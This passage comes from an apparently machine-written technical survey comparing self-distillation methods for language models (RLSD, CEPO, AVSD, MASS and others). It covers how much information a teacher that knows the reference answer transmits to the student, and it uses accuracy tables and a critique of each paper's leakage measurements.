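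The reward also transmits information about $r$. In RLSD, $r$ is the correct final answer, and the checker decides the reward by comparing the student's answer with it. Even plain GRPO therefore transmits up to one bit about $r$ per answer, although the theorem's proof states that the judgment of correctness contains no information about $r$. If a student happens to guess a four-digit code, the reward confirms the guess, and repeated training on that question can make the student memorize the code.

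RLSD's best protection against visible leakage is probably its restriction to tokens the student wrote. If the student never writes a remark such as "the reference solution says", training cannot reinforce it. But Yang and colleagues counted such remarks only for OPSD and its variants. In their comparison of methods, they mark RLSD's leakage risk as not applicable.

### Comparing a right answer with a wrong one

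*CEPO* accepts RLSD's guarantee but argues that its ratio often rewards the wrong tokens. A teacher that knows the answer may make a word like "therefore" more likely simply because it is writing up a known result. CEPO removes such effects with another teacher, whose prompt contains a wrong answer taken from one of the student's failed attempts:

$$\Delta_t = \ln p_T(y_t \mid r^+) - \ln p_T(y_t \mid r^-)$$

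where $r^+$ is the right answer and $r^-$ the wrong one. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, apart from wider clipping and a shorter schedule for $\lambda$. If the student gives "therefore" a probability of 0.1 and both teachers give it 0.3, RLSD's ratio is 3 and CEPO's is 1. If the teacher with the wrong answer gives a token 0.03 and the other gives it 0.3, CEPO's ratio is 10.

The subtraction cancels habits that any answer in the prompt would cause, such as greater confidence or remarks about a reference, so CEPO should transmit them less. But it keeps the difference between one answer and another, which identifies $r$. CEPO should therefore reduce visible leakage more than retained information, although the paper tests neither.

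The paper's results are for two Qwen3-VL models after 50 steps.

| Method | 2B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.73% | 58.36% |
| GRPO | 41.17% | 57.43% |
| OPSD | 34.96% | 56.23% |
| SDPO | 35.70% | 55.75% |
| CEPO | 43.43% | 60.56% |

CEPO had the highest average on both models, but it used five times the learning rate of the other methods. It worked best when both teachers were given only a final answer. The 2B model scored 41.99% when both references were complete attempts, and it did worse than GRPO when they were only the beginnings or ends of attempts.

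*CEPO* states that OPSD and SDPO fell below the starting model on four of five benchmarks and presents this as confirmation of leakage. This doesn't quite match its table, where both methods fell below the starting 2B model on all five benchmarks. On the 4B model, SDPO was below on all five and OPSD on three. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, OPSD scored above the starting model on all five benchmarks and SDPO on three.

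Several differences could explain this. CEPO's OPSD teacher copied the student's weights at every step, while Yang and colleagues updated their teacher every ten steps. Copying at every step also failed in Guo and colleagues' experiments. The CEPO experiments also used smaller models, LoRA, 3,000 geometry problems and teachers that saw only the final answer. If leakage were the main cause, a teacher with less hidden information should have done less damage, not more.

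GRPO serves as a control because it has no teacher. It too left the 4B model less accurate than before training, so training on this dataset can evidently lower accuracy without distillation. A score below the starting model's is therefore not a reliable sign of leakage.

### Whether the teacher's score measures a token's value

RLSD and CEPO assume that a token deserves more credit if the right answer makes it more likely. A token's actual value is how much it improves the student's chance of success, which can be quite different. In the example with two solutions, A and B lead to a right answer equally often, but RLSD gives them different credit.

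Zhang tested how well the teacher's scores predict whether a whole answer is right. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Teacher with the full solution, compared with the student | 0.779 |
| Teacher with half the solution, compared with the student | 0.766 |
| Teacher with the full solution, compared with the one with half | 0.585 |

The half-informed teacher judged answers almost as well as the fully informed one. The signal added by the rest of the solution was only slightly better than chance, so withholding that part loses little. This is the strongest reason to limit what the teacher sees instead of filtering its predictions afterwards. But the test covers whole answers, and a score that separates right answers from wrong ones may not show which steps made an answer right.

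*AVSD* took the 20 tokens with the largest scores in wrong answers and counted how many the teacher would encourage. The share was 12.3% for OPSD and 2.9% for AVSD. The lower share is not clearly an improvement, because a wrong answer usually contains correct steps, which a good teacher should encourage. A better test would have the student continue many times from before and after each token and compare the success rates.

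### Accuracy and leakage

Liu and colleagues compared three of these methods with OPSD on the same models. The table gives average accuracy over three mathematics contests.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.0% | 61.2% | 66.0% | 61.3% |
| OPSD | 41.2% | 62.7% | 69.0% | 63.1% |
| AVSD | 44.7% | 65.6% | 71.5% | 64.8% |
| RLSD | 44.9% | 65.3% | 71.2% | 65.6% |
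| MASS | 46.4% | 67.7% | 73.2% | 68.1% |

MASS, AVSD and RLSD all did better than OPSD on every model. MASS scored highest each time, but its developers ran the comparison. AVSD and RLSD scored within a point of each other, although AVSD trains on a full distribution and RLSD only adjusts the weights of sampled tokens. Methods that transmit very different amounts of information about $r$ can evidently be about equally accurate.

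The papers' other measurements come closer to leakage, but most of them examine the teacher or a side effect.

| Method | Closest measure of leakage | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| AR-OPD | Answers with signs of hidden information | Student |
| MASS | Preference for the given solution over another correct one | Teacher |
| MASS | Use of words such as "wait" and "perhaps" | Student |
| AVSD | Tokens that the teacher encourages in wrong answers | Teacher |
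| DemoPSD | Accuracy on unfamiliar questions | Student |
| RLSD | None | – |
| CEPO | None | – |

Only Zhang counted visible leakage in students trained with a proposed remedy, and that count included both remarks about a reference and unexplained certainty, without separating them. Applying the same counting rules to RLSD and MASS would require only answers from the students trained with those methods.

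None of the six papers measured retained information. Researchers could use Lu and colleagues' membership test and the two-solution test to compare the remedies directly. It is unknown whether any remedy offers a better trade-off between protection and accuracy than differentially private training.
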